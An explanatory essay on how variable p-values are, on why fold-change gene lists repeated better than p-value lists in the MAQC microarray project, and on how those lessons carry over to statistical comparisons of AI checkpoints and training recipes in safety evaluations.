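Critics of p-values often make a separate claim, that repeating even one comparison will give a very different p-value. Cumming (2008), in *Replication and p Intervals*, simulated a typical psychology experiment comparing the verbal ability of children in two school districts. Each experiment tested 32 children from each district. The true difference was 10 points, and the standard deviation within each district was 20.

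Across 25 repetitions of the experiment, the p-value ranged from below 0.001 to 0.76, and 12 results were significant at 0.05. The experiment's statistical power, its chance of finding a significant difference, was 52%.

Cumming also asked what a researcher can expect after obtaining a p-value of 0.05, without knowing the true effect. The calculation uses the z-statistic, which is the observed difference divided by a known standard error. A two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to z = 1.96. The original and the repeat each have sampling error, so the difference between their z-statistics has a variance of 2. An 80% prediction interval for the new z-statistic is therefore

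1.96 ± 1.28 × √2, or from 0.15 to 3.77

Converted to one-sided p-values, the interval runs from 0.00008 to 0.44. *Replication and p Intervals* stresses that the interval is this wide at any sample size, because if a large study and a small study both have p = 0.05, their estimates are the same number of standard errors from zero.

Many researchers expect p-values to vary less than this. Lai, Fidler and Cumming (2012) asked authors in psychology, medicine and statistics to give an interval with an 80% chance of containing the p-value from a repeated experiment. The 360 who replied gave intervals that had, on average, only a 40–50% chance of containing it. Those 360 were 7% of the people contacted, so they may not be typical.

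*The Variability of P-Values* (Boos, 2009) proposes reporting a standard error for the base-10 logarithm of the p-value. In one example, 50 judges each taste three food samples and try to pick out the two that are the same. A judge who guesses at random is right a third of the time. If 25 judges are right, the p-value is 0.011. The standard error of its base-10 logarithm is 1.2, which corresponds to a factor of about 16 in the p-value. An 80% prediction interval for the p-value from a repeat of the experiment runs from 0.00003 to 0.29. Boos suggests that rounding p-values to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 might lose little information.

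Boos also cites Lambert and Hall, who showed mathematically that in large samples with a true effect, the logarithm of the p-value is approximately normal and its standard deviation grows with the square root of the sample size. Very small p-values therefore vary over more orders of magnitude than moderate ones.

When results are judged by a significance threshold, this variation can make studies appear to contradict each other. Amrhein, Korner-Nievergelt and Roth (2017), in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, consider two studies of a real effect, each with 80% power. Both find a significant effect 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and neither does 4% of the time. In the remaining 32%, only one does, even though neither study is flawed.

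### Replies to the critics

In *Modest replication probabilities of p-values–desirable, not regrettable* (Senn, 2025), an older letter reposted on a statistics blog, Senn accepts that a result with p = 0.05 has about a 50% chance of being significant again in a study of the same size, if the researcher starts with no information about the effect. He argues that p-values should behave this way. If one significant result almost guaranteed another, researchers could count the second result as evidence before running the second study. He adds that a long series of trials would be convincing evidence for a treatment even if only half were significant.

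Cumming recommends replacing p-values with confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values for the effect. He calculates that a 95% confidence interval has an 83% chance of containing the average from a repeated study. Savalei and Dunn (2015), in *Is the call to abandon p-values the red herring*, reply that confidence intervals and p-values rest on the same information and are equally open to manipulation. They cite an experiment in which presenting results as confidence intervals did not make readers less likely to think of them as either significant or not. They think larger studies, direct replication and publishing null results would do more to make research repeatable.

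Vsevolozhskaya, Ruiz and Zaykin (2017) show in *Bayesian prediction intervals for assessing P-value variability in prospective replication studies* that treating Cumming's prediction interval as an 80% range for the replication p-value after a particular result assumes that every effect size was equally likely beforehand. In genetics, most true effects are tiny, so a p-value near 0.05 is more likely to be partly due to luck, and the replication p-value will tend to be larger than Cumming's interval implies.

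They simulated a case in which true effects had a standard deviation of only half a standard error. Cumming's 80% interval contained the new p-value 58% of the time for results near p = 0.05, and 17% of the time for results below 0.001. Their own formula, which allows for the small true effects, gives an 80% interval from about 0.04 to 0.84 after p = 0.05, compared with Cumming's 0.00008 to 0.44. P-values look no steadier under this formula, and forecasting the next one requires some idea of how large effects in the field usually are, as well as the last p-value.

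### Why fickle p-values do not explain the MAQC lists

The variation in Cumming's simulation cannot explain why fold change outperformed p-values in the MAQC data. His simulation assumes a known standard deviation, so the p-value depends only on the observed difference. Ranking the 25 experiments by the size of that difference would give the same order as ranking them by p-value.

Cumming arranges 24 of the results as four imaginary studies, each measuring the same six effects, all real and equally large. Effects 1, 3, 5 and 6 are significant in the first study and effects 1, 2 and 4 in the second, so only effect 1 appears in both lists. Two laboratories' gene lists can disagree in much the same way. Ranking the effects by estimated size would not make the studies agree better, because within each study it gives the same order as ranking by p-value.

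The observed differences were unstable too. The standard error was 5 points, half the true difference of 10. A p-value of 0.76 corresponds to a difference of about 1.5 points in either direction, and a p-value below 0.001 to a difference of more than 16. The p-values make this variation look more dramatic. In *The p-value is a random variable*, Gelman objects that converting z-statistics to p-values makes small, noisy differences look huge, such as the gap between 0.1 and 0.001. But the conversion does not affect rankings, because a larger z-statistic always gives a smaller p-value. Gelman also notes that every summary of data varies from sample to sample, not just the p-value.

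In the MAQC data, most of the instability came from the denominator of the t-statistic. Shi and colleagues' gene with a fourfold change has a true difference of 21 standard errors. Random error changes its measured log2 fold change by about 5%, but its t-statistic by about 30%. In Cumming's example, the true difference is only 2 standard errors, so the observed difference is very noisy. Estimating the standard deviation from 64 children would add little noise, because the estimate would typically be off by only about 9%.

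The noise in t comes from both the measured fold change and the estimated standard error. By the formula for the variance of t, with five readings per group, the two contribute equally when the true difference is about 3.5 standard errors, which is a 1.26-fold change at the MAQC noise level. Ranking by fold change avoids most of the noise in t for genes with much larger changes, but for genes with smaller changes, most of the noise comes from the fold change itself and remains in the ranking.

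## Whether a repeatable ranking is also a correct one

Two laboratories can produce the same gene list because both found the genes that differ most or because both made the same error, so high overlap does not show that the list is correct. Witten and Tibshirani raised this objection in 2007, soon after the MAQC project published its results. They supported it with a ranking that is even more repeatable than fold change but is a poor guide to which genes differ.

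### Errors that repeat

Their artificial statistic, which they did not recommend for practical use, is a difference between two cubes:

P = (average log2 level under control)³ − (average log2 level under treatment)³

Witten and Tibshirani compared gene lists from two separate sets of six control and six treatment arrays, first with the rat data from Guo and colleagues and then with data from a prostate cancer study. Lists ranked by P overlapped more than lists ranked by fold change, which overlapped more than lists ranked by t-statistics. But in simulated data, where they knew the true order, P ranked the genes poorly.

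Some algebra helps to explain this. If d is the difference between the two averages and m is the midpoint between them, then

P = d × (3m² + d²/4)

So P is roughly proportional to the log2 fold change multiplied by the square of the gene's log2 brightness. A bright gene that doubles, from a log2 level of 13 to 14, has a P of 547 (ignoring the sign). A dim gene that rises fourfold, from 4 to 6, has a P of 152. Most genes are about as bright in one experiment as in the next, so multiplying by brightness makes the lists more alike, even if brightness has nothing to do with the treatment.

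Witten and Tibshirani argue instead that noisy genes get large values in experiment after experiment, because a single unusual reading can move an average a long way and cubing the average magnifies the effect. Both P and fold change would then partly measure how noisy a gene is. As evidence, they report that fold change repeated less well when they calculated it from medians, which unusual readings affect less.

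That evidence is weak. When readings are normally distributed, the median of six is a less precise estimate than the average, so lists based on medians would repeat less well anyway. *A Systems Biology Comparison of Ovarian Cancers Implicates Putative Somatic Driver Mutations* also reports the opposite result, that lists based on medians repeated better than lists based on averages across two independent groups of patients. A noisy gene with no true change is as likely to fall as to rise, so two laboratories would give it opposite directions half the time. The MAQC analysts counted those cases as disagreements, whereas Witten and Tibshirani's definition of agreement requires only that the gene be on both lists.

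Ranking genes by brightness alone shows that a repeatable ranking can be a poor one. *A weighted average difference method for detecting differentially expressed genes* (Kadota, Nakai and Shimizu, 2008) proposed a ranking called WAD, which weights each gene's log2 fold change by its relative brightness. *Ranking differentially expressed genes from Affymetrix gene expression data* (Kadota, Nakai and Shimizu, 2009) then ranked the MAQC genes by the brightness weight alone. Across six laboratories, these lists overlapped more than fold-change lists did under all nine methods tested for processing the raw data. The weight is an average over both samples, so this ranking does not compare them, and it would produce much the same list at every laboratory even if the samples were identical. It was clearly worse than the other methods at picking out genes that truly differed.

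Fold change can have a repeatable bias too. Chen and colleagues, in *Reproducibility of microarray data*, describe a gene's measured brightness with a simple approximation:

brightness = α × amount of RNA + β

Here β is background signal, some of it from other genes' RNA sticking to the wrong spot. Suppose α is 1 and β is 10 for two genes. One gene falls tenfold, from 100 units of RNA to 10, and the other falls fivefold, from 1,000 units to 200. The measured ratios are 110/20 = 5.5 and 1,010/210 = 4.8, which rank the genes correctly. But if the first gene's tenfold fall is from 10 units to 1, its measured ratio is only 20/11 = 1.8, and it ranks below the other gene. Every laboratory using the same type of array would make the same mistake, and running more arrays would not correct it.

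The MAQC data contain signs of such biases. Chen and colleagues tested whether each gene's pattern across the four samples A to D was consistent. Patterns were significantly inconsistent for 1–18% of genes between laboratories using the same platform (depending on the platform), 30% between the five platforms, and 39–72% between a single platform and PCR. These percentages partly depend on how much data went into each test, because even a trivial inconsistency becomes significant with many arrays and little noise. One gene had consistent patterns on all five microarray platforms, but its PCR pattern differed significantly from each of them. Either the arrays share an error for that gene or the PCR assay is wrong, and we can't tell which from the arrays' agreement.

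### What "most different" means

An analyst needs a true order to measure a ranking's accuracy against. In the second of two simulations by Witten and Tibshirani, which ranking was most accurate depended on how they defined that order.

The first simulation had two kinds of gene, those that differed between groups and those that did not. In the version based on the rat data, each group had six arrays, and 6,000 of the 31,000 genes differed, each by one of its own standard deviations. Accuracy was the share of selected genes that truly differed. The ordinary t-statistic, a modified t-statistic and log2 fold change were about equally accurate, and the ratio of raw averages was slightly less so. With six arrays per group, a shift of one standard deviation is only 1.7 standard errors, so no ranking could separate the two kinds of gene cleanly.

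The second simulation kept more features of real data. For each gene, Witten and Tibshirani took the averages and standard deviations observed in a real experiment, treated them as the true values and drew new readings from them. No gene was then exactly unchanged, so they needed a true order instead of a true set. They tried two:

- the absolute difference between a gene's true log2 averages
- the same difference divided by the gene's true standard deviation

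Fold change was more accurate under the first definition, and the t-statistics were more accurate under the second. Witten and Tibshirani conclude that the choice between fold change and a modified t-statistic is a biological question, not a statistical one. A biologist who cares about large changes in a gene's activity should use fold change, and one who cares about changes that stand out from the gene's usual variation should use a modified t-statistic.

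The simulation may exaggerate the difference between the two answers. In a small experiment, the observed standard deviations differ between genes partly by chance, so treating them as the true values overstates how much the noise varies between genes. The simulation also treats the observed shifts as real, although some of them are partly noise.

Whether to divide by the standard deviation also depends on the source of the variation. In a study of patients, a gene's standard deviation describes how much people differ, and a gene that separates the sick from the healthy has to differ between the two groups by more than that. In the main MAQC experiment, every array measured the same RNA, so the standard deviation describes variation from the equipment. A better scanner would reduce it and change the "true" order of the genes, even though the samples were the same. The absolute difference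 is therefore the more natural target for the MAQC data.

### Correct lists that disagree and false lists that agree

Chen and colleagues examined the genes that two laboratories' top-100 lists did not share, one list from the Affymetrix platform and the other from Applied Biosystems. The lists shared 14 genes when ranked by p-value and 64 when ranked by fold change. The 86 unshared genes in the p-value comparison all differed at least 8.5-fold between the samples, with p-values below 10⁻²⁹. The 36 unshared genes in the fold-change comparison all differed at least about 4.2-fold, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁷. All of these genes almost certainly differ between the samples, so neither ranking was selecting false positives.

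They also built a reference set from the MAQC data. A gene counted as differing if its p-value was 0.00001 or less on at least two platforms, and as unchanged if at least two platforms showed with high confidence that its fold change was close to 1. This gave 8,187 differing genes and 420 unchanged ones. When they selected 4,000 genes on each platform, each list contained between 1 and 14 false positives, so every list was more than 99.6% correct, however little it overlapped with the others.

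This test was easy to pass because about 95% of the genes in the reference set differed in expression. Even a list of 4,000 drawn from it at random would have contained only about 200 false positives. The reference set also came from the same arrays it was used to judge, and it left out about 3,500 genes whose status was unclear. Still, the test shows that low overlap between p-value lists was not evidence of false positives in the MAQC experiment, where thousands of genes differed.

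Chen and colleagues object that the MAQC rule, which ranks genes by fold change with a lenient p-value cutoff, could return a list made up entirely of false positives when a treatment has no effect. Among 12,091 unchanged genes, about 600 would pass a cutoff of 0.05 by chance and about 120 would pass a cutoff of 0.01, enough to fill a list of 100. They point out that drug and toxicity testing starts from the assumption of no effect, and therefore question recommending a method for regulatory use after trying it only on samples that differ greatly.

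Ranking by p-value and taking the top 100 would fail in the same way, because it fills the list whether or not any gene differs. An analyst can avoid this by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests and listing only genes with p-values below the result. With 12,091 tests, the threshold is about 0.000004, and the list would be empty at least 95% of the time if no gene differed.

High overlap between fold-change lists does not necessarily mean the lists are correct. All four platforms in the project's rat study measured the same animals, so their lists could have overlapped well because of chance differences between the rats, even if the treatments had done nothing.

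### Simulations with known truth

Shi and colleagues answered part of this criticism with simulations. When they simulated samples A and B, p-value lists contained hardly any false positives, but about 4,000 of the 15,000 genes differed at least twofold. They therefore simulated two harder cases. In one, fewer than 50 genes differed more than twofold, most of the other differing genes changed by less than 1.3-fold, and 10,000 genes did not change. In the other, many genes differed, but by similarly small amounts.

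Ranking by fold change alone now produced many false positives on long lists. A rough calculation for the first case shows why. If replicate readings vary by 35%, the measured log2 fold change of an unchanged gene has a standard deviation of about 0.31 with five readings per group. Of 10,000 unchanged genes, about a dozen would appear to change at least twofold and about 600 at least 1.5-fold. Because there were so few large true changes, these unchanged genes would fill many of the places on a list of 500. The calculation assumes that every gene is equally noisy, but in the simulation some were noisier than others, which would push still more unchanged genes up the ranking.

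Adding a p-value cutoff to the fold-change ranking reduced false positives to about the level of the p-value lists. When readings varied by more than 10%, it also made the lists more repeatable than ranking by fold change or p-value alone. The cutoff therefore improved both accuracy and repeatability in weak and noisy data.

Shi and colleagues described these false-positive results without publishing the counts, and it is unclear how lenient the cutoff could be. They tried cutoffs of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 and reported that the two strictest performed best overall. Among 10,000 unchanged genes, about 10 would pass a cutoff of 0.001 and about 500 would pass 0.05. The 0.05 cutoff that the project tried on its own data would therefore protect much less against false positives in an experiment with few real changes.

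Fan, Shi and colleagues (2009), in *Investigation of reproducibility of differentially expressed genes in DNA microarrays*, covered a wider range of conditions. They simulated 12,000 genes with four levels of noise, three typical sizes of change and either 5 or 50 samples per group, and ran each of the 24 combinations twice. Across these conditions, ranking by fold change gave higher overlap than ranking by p-value. Larger groups increased the overlap for both. Because the data were simulated, Fan and colleagues could also have counted false positives, but they measured only overlap. Their study is therefore further evidence that fold-change lists are repeatable, but it doesn't show whether they are correct.

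### The moderated t-statistic

Fold change ignores noise, while the ordinary t-statistic relies on a poor estimate of it. A moderated t-statistic is a compromise between them. The version in SAM is

moderated t = d / (s + s₀)

where d is the log2 fold change, s is its estimated standard error and s₀ is a constant that is the same for every gene. Witten and Tibshirani point out that this formula includes both of the other rankings. When s₀ is zero, it gives the ordinary t-statistic. When s₀ is much larger than any gene's s, the denominators are almost equal and the genes fall into fold-change order.

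In the earlier example, gene 1 had an elevenfold but noisy shift, and gene 2 had a tiny but very consistent one.

| s₀ | Moderated t, gene 1 | Moderated t, gene 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 12.25 | Gene 2 |
| 0.01 | 1.68 | 1.28 | Gene 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.14 | Gene 1 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.01 | Gene 1 |

Even a constant of 0.01 reverses the order, because it is several times gene 2's standard error of 0.0012 but tiny next to gene 1's 2.08. SAM sets this constant, s₀, from the data by minimizing the statistic's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its average). Witten and Tibshirani advise against using the ordinary t-statistic for microarrays. They never found it more accurate or more repeatable than the SAM version. They add that some value of s₀ between SAM's value and infinity might be more accurate than either SAM or fold change.

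The software package limma steadies the noise estimate differently. It replaces each gene's variance with a weighted average of that variance and a typical variance for all the genes, giving the typical variance more weight when the genes seem about equally noisy. For example, if the typical standard deviation is 0.15, the two variances have equal weight and a gene gets an estimated standard deviation of 0.07 by chance, limma would raise that estimate to about 0.12.

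Kadota and Shimizu (2011), in *Evaluating methods for ranking differentially expressed genes*, compared eight rankings on the MAQC data, including SAM, limma's moderated t-statistic, fold change and their own WAD. They measured overlap as the percentage of the top 100 genes that three laboratories had in common. They measured accuracy, using PCR readings of 905 genes, as the probability that a gene that truly differed would rank above one that did not. A random ranking would score 50%. They defined "truly differed" in two ways, first by a t-test on the PCR readings (817 genes) and then by a PCR fold change of more than two (553 genes). The table gives their results averaged over the five platforms.

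| Ranking | Overlap, A against B | Overlap, C against D | Accuracy, A against B (truth by t-test) | Accuracy, A against B (truth by fold change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAD | 85% | 60% | 71% | 77% |
| Fold change | 78% | 12% | 69% | 78% |
| SAM | 59% | 20% | 69% | 78% |
| limma | 21% | 13% | 70% | 77% |

For samples A and B, fold-change lists overlapped almost four times as much as limma lists, but the two rankings were about equally accurate. Overlap was calculated from only the top 100 genes, and accuracy from the whole ranking of the PCR genes. A method can separate differing genes from unchanged ones quite well and still rank the differing genes in an unstable order.

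The small differences in accuracy mostly fit Witten and Tibshirani's argument. On all five platforms and for both pairs of samples, limma was more accurate than fold change when a t-test defined the truth, and less accurate when a twofold difference did. With a second PCR technology, however, which covered 161 of the genes, limma was more accurate in 19 of 20 comparisons, including nine of the ten in which fold change defined the truth.

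How SAM compared with fold change depended on how much the samples differed. Its lists overlapped less than fold-change lists on all five platforms for A against B, but more on all five for the mixtures C and D. Shi and colleagues had found that SAM's overlap approached that of fold change for A against B but did not exceed it. They reported similar findings for the rat data but gave no SAM results for C against D. Kadota and Shimizu also ranked every probe on each array, including those for barely active genes. No true difference between C and D can exceed threefold, so noise in the dimmest probes could easily produce the largest fold changes. SAM would rank such probes lower because their readings vary so much.

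WAD had the highest average overlap for both pairs of samples. It also did well on accuracy, even though it ranks bright genes higher, as Witten and Tibshirani's artificial statistic does. In real arrays the readings for bright genes are usually more dependable, so brightness is somewhat informative. However, Kadota and Shimizu invented WAD, and they based it on the observation that known marker genes tend to be highly active. If bright genes are easier for biologists to discover and confirm, WAD will tend to score better on tests that rely on confirmed genes.

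### Small sequencing studies

Microarray researchers rarely had enough samples to learn what a much larger study would have found. Sequencing researchers now have data sets with dozens of samples per group, so they can draw many small "studies" from one data set and compare the results of each with those from the full data set.

Degen and Medo (2025), in *Replicability of bulk RNA-Seq differential expression and enrichment analysis results*, did this with 18 data sets. Most compared tumours with healthy tissue or one type of breast tumour with another, and each had between 39 and 161 samples per group. For each of ten sizes, from 3 to 15 samples per group, they drew 100 small cohorts from every data set, making 18,000 in all. They analysed each cohort with standard software, looking for genes that differed by significantly more than twofold, and treated the result from the full data set as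 the truth. They then calculated three quantities:

- replicability, the number of genes on both of two cohorts' lists divided by the number on either
- precision, the share of a cohort's list that was correct
- recall, the share of the true genes that the cohort found

With three samples per group, replicability was below 0.5 in every data set except one from yeast. But in 10 of the 18 data sets, precision exceeded 0.9 once cohorts had more than five samples per group. With fewer than seven samples per group, recall was below 0.5 in every data set except the yeast one. Degen and Medo conclude that the lists disagreed mainly because each cohort missed many true genes, and less because the cohorts picked up false ones.

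Missed genes alone can keep replicability low. With 15 samples per group, the median recall was 41%. If each cohort yielded a random 41% of the true genes and no false positives, two lists would have a replicability of only 0.26. In practice, cohorts tend to yield the same strong genes, so real lists would overlap more.

These lists have low overlap and high accuracy, the reverse of Witten and Tibshirani's artificial statistic. Earlier microarray studies had suggested the same pattern. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2008) drew small subsamples from real and simulated data and found that the resulting lists agreed poorly, but each tended to have a low rate of false discoveries.

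Low overlap can also mean that the lists are wrong. The worst results came from a comparison of two similar types of breast tumour, luminal A and luminal B. Few genes truly differed by more than twofold, and the tumours within each type varied a great deal. With three samples per group, the middle half of a gene's estimated fold changes straddled the twofold threshold for 31% of all genes, compared with 4% in yeast, whose samples were nearly uniform within each group. Genes in the tumour comparison were therefore listed by chance, and precision was poor.

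*High heterogeneity undermines generalization of differential expression results in RNA-Seq analysis*, an earlier study of tumour and normal tissue, reports that a large proportion of the selected genes failed to replicate even with large samples, and recommends at least 10 samples per group if possible. Degen and Medo agree that findings from small cohorts replicate poorly, but they don't agree that those findings are therefore usually false.

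Their results for groups of related genes also show that equally replicable lists can have different errors. Biologists often test whether sets of genes with a shared function have changed. With 15 samples per group, lists of gene sets had about the same median replicability as lists of single genes. But the gene-set lists had a larger share of false positives (median precision was 0.75, compared with 0.95 for genes) and missed a smaller share of true findings (median recall was 0.73, compared with 0.41).

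A researcher with one small cohort cannot calculate precision, so Degen and Medo looked for something that would predict it. They resampled each cohort with replacement 25 times, recalculated every gene's log2 fold change and measured how closely the new ranking correlated with the original. Among cohorts with 10 samples per group and a correlation above 0.9, 96% had a precision above 0.9. They advise caution when the correlation is below 0.8.

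In these data, then, a stable fold-change ranking was a useful sign that the gene list was correct. The resampling tests how much the ranking depends on which patients were in the cohort. The MAQC laboratories could not detect this source of error because they all measured the same RNA. Resampling cannot detect a bias that affects every sample, such as background signal. Degen and Medo's measure of precision could not detect such a bias either, because the full data sets would have it too.

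## How comparing checkpoints resembles and differs from comparing RNA samples

An evaluator comparing two checkpoints has much the same task as an MAQC laboratory comparing two RNA samples, which is to measure many things on both and report which differ most. No one appears to have repeated the MAQC design with AI checkpoints, so whether its results apply to them depends on how closely the parts of the two experiments match.

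| Gene study | Checkpoint comparison | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Prompt, behaviour or benchmark | Arrays cover the whole genome, but prompts are a small sample of possible prompts |
| RNA samples A and B | Two checkpoints | Successive checkpoints may barely differ |
| Average level of a gene | Rate of a behaviour | A rate largely determines its own noise |
| Technical replicate: the same RNA measured again | Another answer sampled from the same weights | Answers are much cheaper |
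| Biological replicate: another rat or cell culture | Another model trained from the same recipe | Training a large model again is very expensive |
| Platform | Set of prompts for the same behaviour | Anyone can write a new set |
| Site | Laboratory with its own test software and judge | Laboratories often follow different rules |

### How good the match is

The result of a checkpoint comparison depends partly on which test requests were chosen, whereas the choice of genes is not a concern for the MAQC results. Someone testing whether a checkpoint helps with fraud picks a few hundred requests from many possible ones, and another few hundred would give a somewhat different rate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise, and calls the variation between answers to the same request prediction noise. Repeating a test on the same requests shows only the prediction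 noise. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, add the choice of tasks as another source of variation, and warn that analysing only one source can understate the total.

Repeated answers correspond closely to technical replicates. Wang points out that an evaluator can draw any number of independent answers from a fixed checkpoint, whereas people cannot fully forget their earlier thoughts and doctors cannot undo a treatment. Repeated answers are as easy to miscount as technical replicates. Bell (2016), in *Replicates and repeats*, describes a mouse experiment with a stated sample size of seven, although the seven values came from only two mice. The sample size was actually two, and Bell says the authors should not have given a p-value. Similarly, 20 answers from each of two trained models are 40 answers from only two models.

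Newly trained models correspond to new animals, but models are trained in stages. For each recipe, Chang and colleagues took three base models that Magnusson and colleagues had pretrained with different seeds, and post-trained each of them twice. This is a little like taking two rats from each of three litters. In their data, the pretraining run accounted for 32% of the variance in average non-refusal rates, the post-training seed for 19%, and the recipe for the rest.

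The resemblance is weakest for studies performed at several institutions, which *Statistical methods for quantitative mass spectrometry proteomic experiments with labeling* calls institutional replication. The MAQC sites followed standard procedures, but AI evaluators often don't. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused a task, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. The testing company Artificial Analysis included these fallback answers in its scores. Another company, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one with the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

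Judges can add errors of their own. Suppose a judge catches a share a of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share b of harmless ones. If the true harmful rate is p, then

measured rate = a × p + b × (1 − p)

This resembles the formula for a gene's brightness, with b corresponding to the background signal. If a is 90% and b is 1%, true rates of 0.1% and 0.4% become measured rates of 1.09% and 1.36%. The fourfold change shrinks to 1.25-fold, and every laboratory that uses this judge will find the same wrong value. The difference between the two rates shrinks much less, from 0.30 to 0.27 percentage points.

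That calculation assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on both checkpoints. If the judge scores long answers higher and one checkpoint writes longer ones, it can create a false difference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example of a judge that agreed substantially with human raters but still produced a false difference that looked highly significant. Scoring more answers would make such a result look more certain without correcting the error.

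### Claims about checkpoints and claims about recipes

The claim "this checkpoint refuses more often than that one" is about two particular sets of weights, while "this recipe produces models that refuse more often" is about every model the recipe could produce. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction in *The MultiBERTs* for BERT, an early Google language model studied in thousands of papers, mostly through the same few released checkpoints. They trained 25 new versions with different seeds. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the new ones, but it beat all 25 on one benchmark and did worse than them on another. Small changes in the training setup may explain part of these differences. Even so, a researcher with only the original could not have known which of its results were typical.

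A low p-value can show that two checkpoints differ without showing that a change in the training recipe caused the difference. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports that three small Turkish language models, trained on identical data with different seeds, failed an identity test 3, 9 and 18 times in 50 trials. If the trials were independent, the gap between 3 and 18 has a p-value of about 0.0002, so those two checkpoints almost certainly differ. But they share the same recipe, and someone who had trained one of them on slightly different data might easily have credited the data with the improvement.

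| Claim | What the evaluator must repeat |
|---|---|
| This checkpoint differs from that one on these prompts | Sampled answers |
| This checkpoint differs from that one on prompts of this kind | Sampled answers, over many prompts |
| This recipe differs from that one | Training, with each new model answering many prompts |

A company deciding which of two finished models to release needs only a checkpoint claim. Users get those particular weights, so it does not matter to them whether another training run would have done as well. Anthropic made such a claim when it reported that Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in a test about election integrity. Researchers who propose a new safety training method are making a recipe claim, because other people will apply the method to other models. The main MAQC result was equivalent to a checkpoint claim, because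 every laboratory measured the same two RNA samples.

Rahnenführer and colleagues advise biologists with a limited budget to spend it on biological replicates if they want to compare biological conditions. The same reasoning applies to recipes. Let v be the variance in true rates between models from one recipe. If an evaluator trains m models and tests each with n independent trials, the recipe's average rate has

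variance ≈ (v + p(1 − p)/n) / m

More trials shrink only the second term inside the brackets. Once n is large, almost all the remaining noise comes from v, and only more training runs can reduce that noise.

Pairing can help researchers learn more from a few training runs. To test whether an extra training stage makes models safer, they can apply it to several base models and compare each one with and without it. Each base model's peculiarities then affect both versions and partly cancel. Cancer researchers do the same when they take tumour and normal tissue from each patient, and they count each pair as one biological replicate. Sellam and colleagues recommend this design where possible. When the recipes differ from the start of pretraining, the models can't be paired, so they treat the two sets as independent.

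### Noise that follows from the rate

For a checkpoint claim, the main statistical difference from the gene studies is that yes-or-no outcomes have a known relation between average and noise. Score an answer 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not. The average score is the rate, p. Because 1 squared is 1 and 0 squared is 0, the average squared score is also p. The variance of a single score is the average square minus the square of the average, or p − p². Over n independent trials, the observed rate therefore has

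variance = p(1 − p) / n

At a rate of 40% with 500 trials, the standard error is √(0.24/500), or 2.2 percentage points. An evaluator has to estimate the standard error from the observed rate, but if that rate is off by a full standard error, the estimate is off by only about 1%. By contrast, with five readings per group, a laboratory's estimate of a gene's standard deviation is typically off by about 25%.

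*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) used this property to test published results without the individual answers. The 2024 Llama 3 report gives the accuracy of nine models on MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 questions. Chandrahas rebuilt a list of right and wrong answers from each accuracy and compared every pair of models. After correction for the 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. This method would not work on a table of average gene levels, because an average does not show how much the readings varied.

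Evaluators can also lose this advantage if they estimate noise, as is common, by running a whole test several times and taking the standard deviation of the overall scores. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of a correct answer. The variance estimate based on the five overall scores was itself about 500 times as variable as one based on the individual answers, with a typical error of about 71% compared with 3%. The formula for five readings of a gene gives the same 71%, √(2/4).

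With equal numbers of trials, the z-statistic for a behaviour is

z = (p_B − p_A) / √((p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / n)

The quantity √(p(1 − p)) is 0.50 at a rate of 50% and 0.46 at 30% or 70%. For behaviours with rates between 30% and 70%, the denominators differ by less than a tenth, so the rankings by difference and by p-value are nearly the same. A second laboratory would also calculate nearly the same denominators. The noise in the denominators that made the MAQC p-value lists inconsistent is therefore largely absent, and the p-value ranking should repeat about as well as the ranking by difference.

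### When the trials are not independent

The formula requires independent trials, and several answers to one prompt are not independent evidence about prompts in general. If prompt i has its own rate pᵢ, the variance splits exactly into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The first part is prediction noise and the second is data noise. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a checkpoint always refuses half the prompts and never refuses the other half. Its refusal rate is then 50% every time an evaluator reruns the test on the same prompts, so there is no prediction noise, but a new set of prompts could give a noticeably different rate.

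For a more typical case, suppose the overall rate is 40% and the rates for individual prompts have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Asking 500 prompts once each gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Asking 25 prompts 20 times each also yields 500 answers, but the standard error of the estimated rate for prompts of that kind is 6.2 points. Treating those answers as 500 independent trials repeats Bell's mouse error and makes the noise look almost three times smaller than it is.

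Giving both checkpoints the same prompts removes some of the data noise from the measured difference between them, because a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference on a single question was usually close to p(1 − p), about half of what it would be if each model had answered different questions. Those tests all measured whether answers were correct and did not measure safety.

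### When the noise must be estimated after all

To make a claim about a recipe, the evaluator has to know v, the variance between models from the same recipe, which can't be calculated from the average rate alone. In the *ufakzeka-1* example, the three models averaged 10 failures in 50 trials. Their counts had a standard deviation of 7.5, compared with the roughly 2.8 expected if all three had the same true rate of 20%.

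That 7.5 is a very rough estimate. If the counts for different seeds are roughly normal, three of them are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from half to six times the observed value. Wang's more precise estimate cannot help here, because it is accurate only when each answer has its own independent randomness, and a training seed can shift the answers to many prompts together.

The MAQC problem can therefore also occur when comparing checkpoints. Suppose researchers train three models from each of two recipes, using different random seeds, and rank 20 behaviours by t-statistic. Each behaviour's noise estimate has only 4 degrees of freedom, even if every model answered thousands of prompts. For large effects, the standard deviation of t is then about half its average, so the ranking depends heavily on which behaviours happened to vary little between seeds. Ranking by the difference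 in average rates avoids this problem because, like ranking by fold change, it doesn't divide by the noise estimate.

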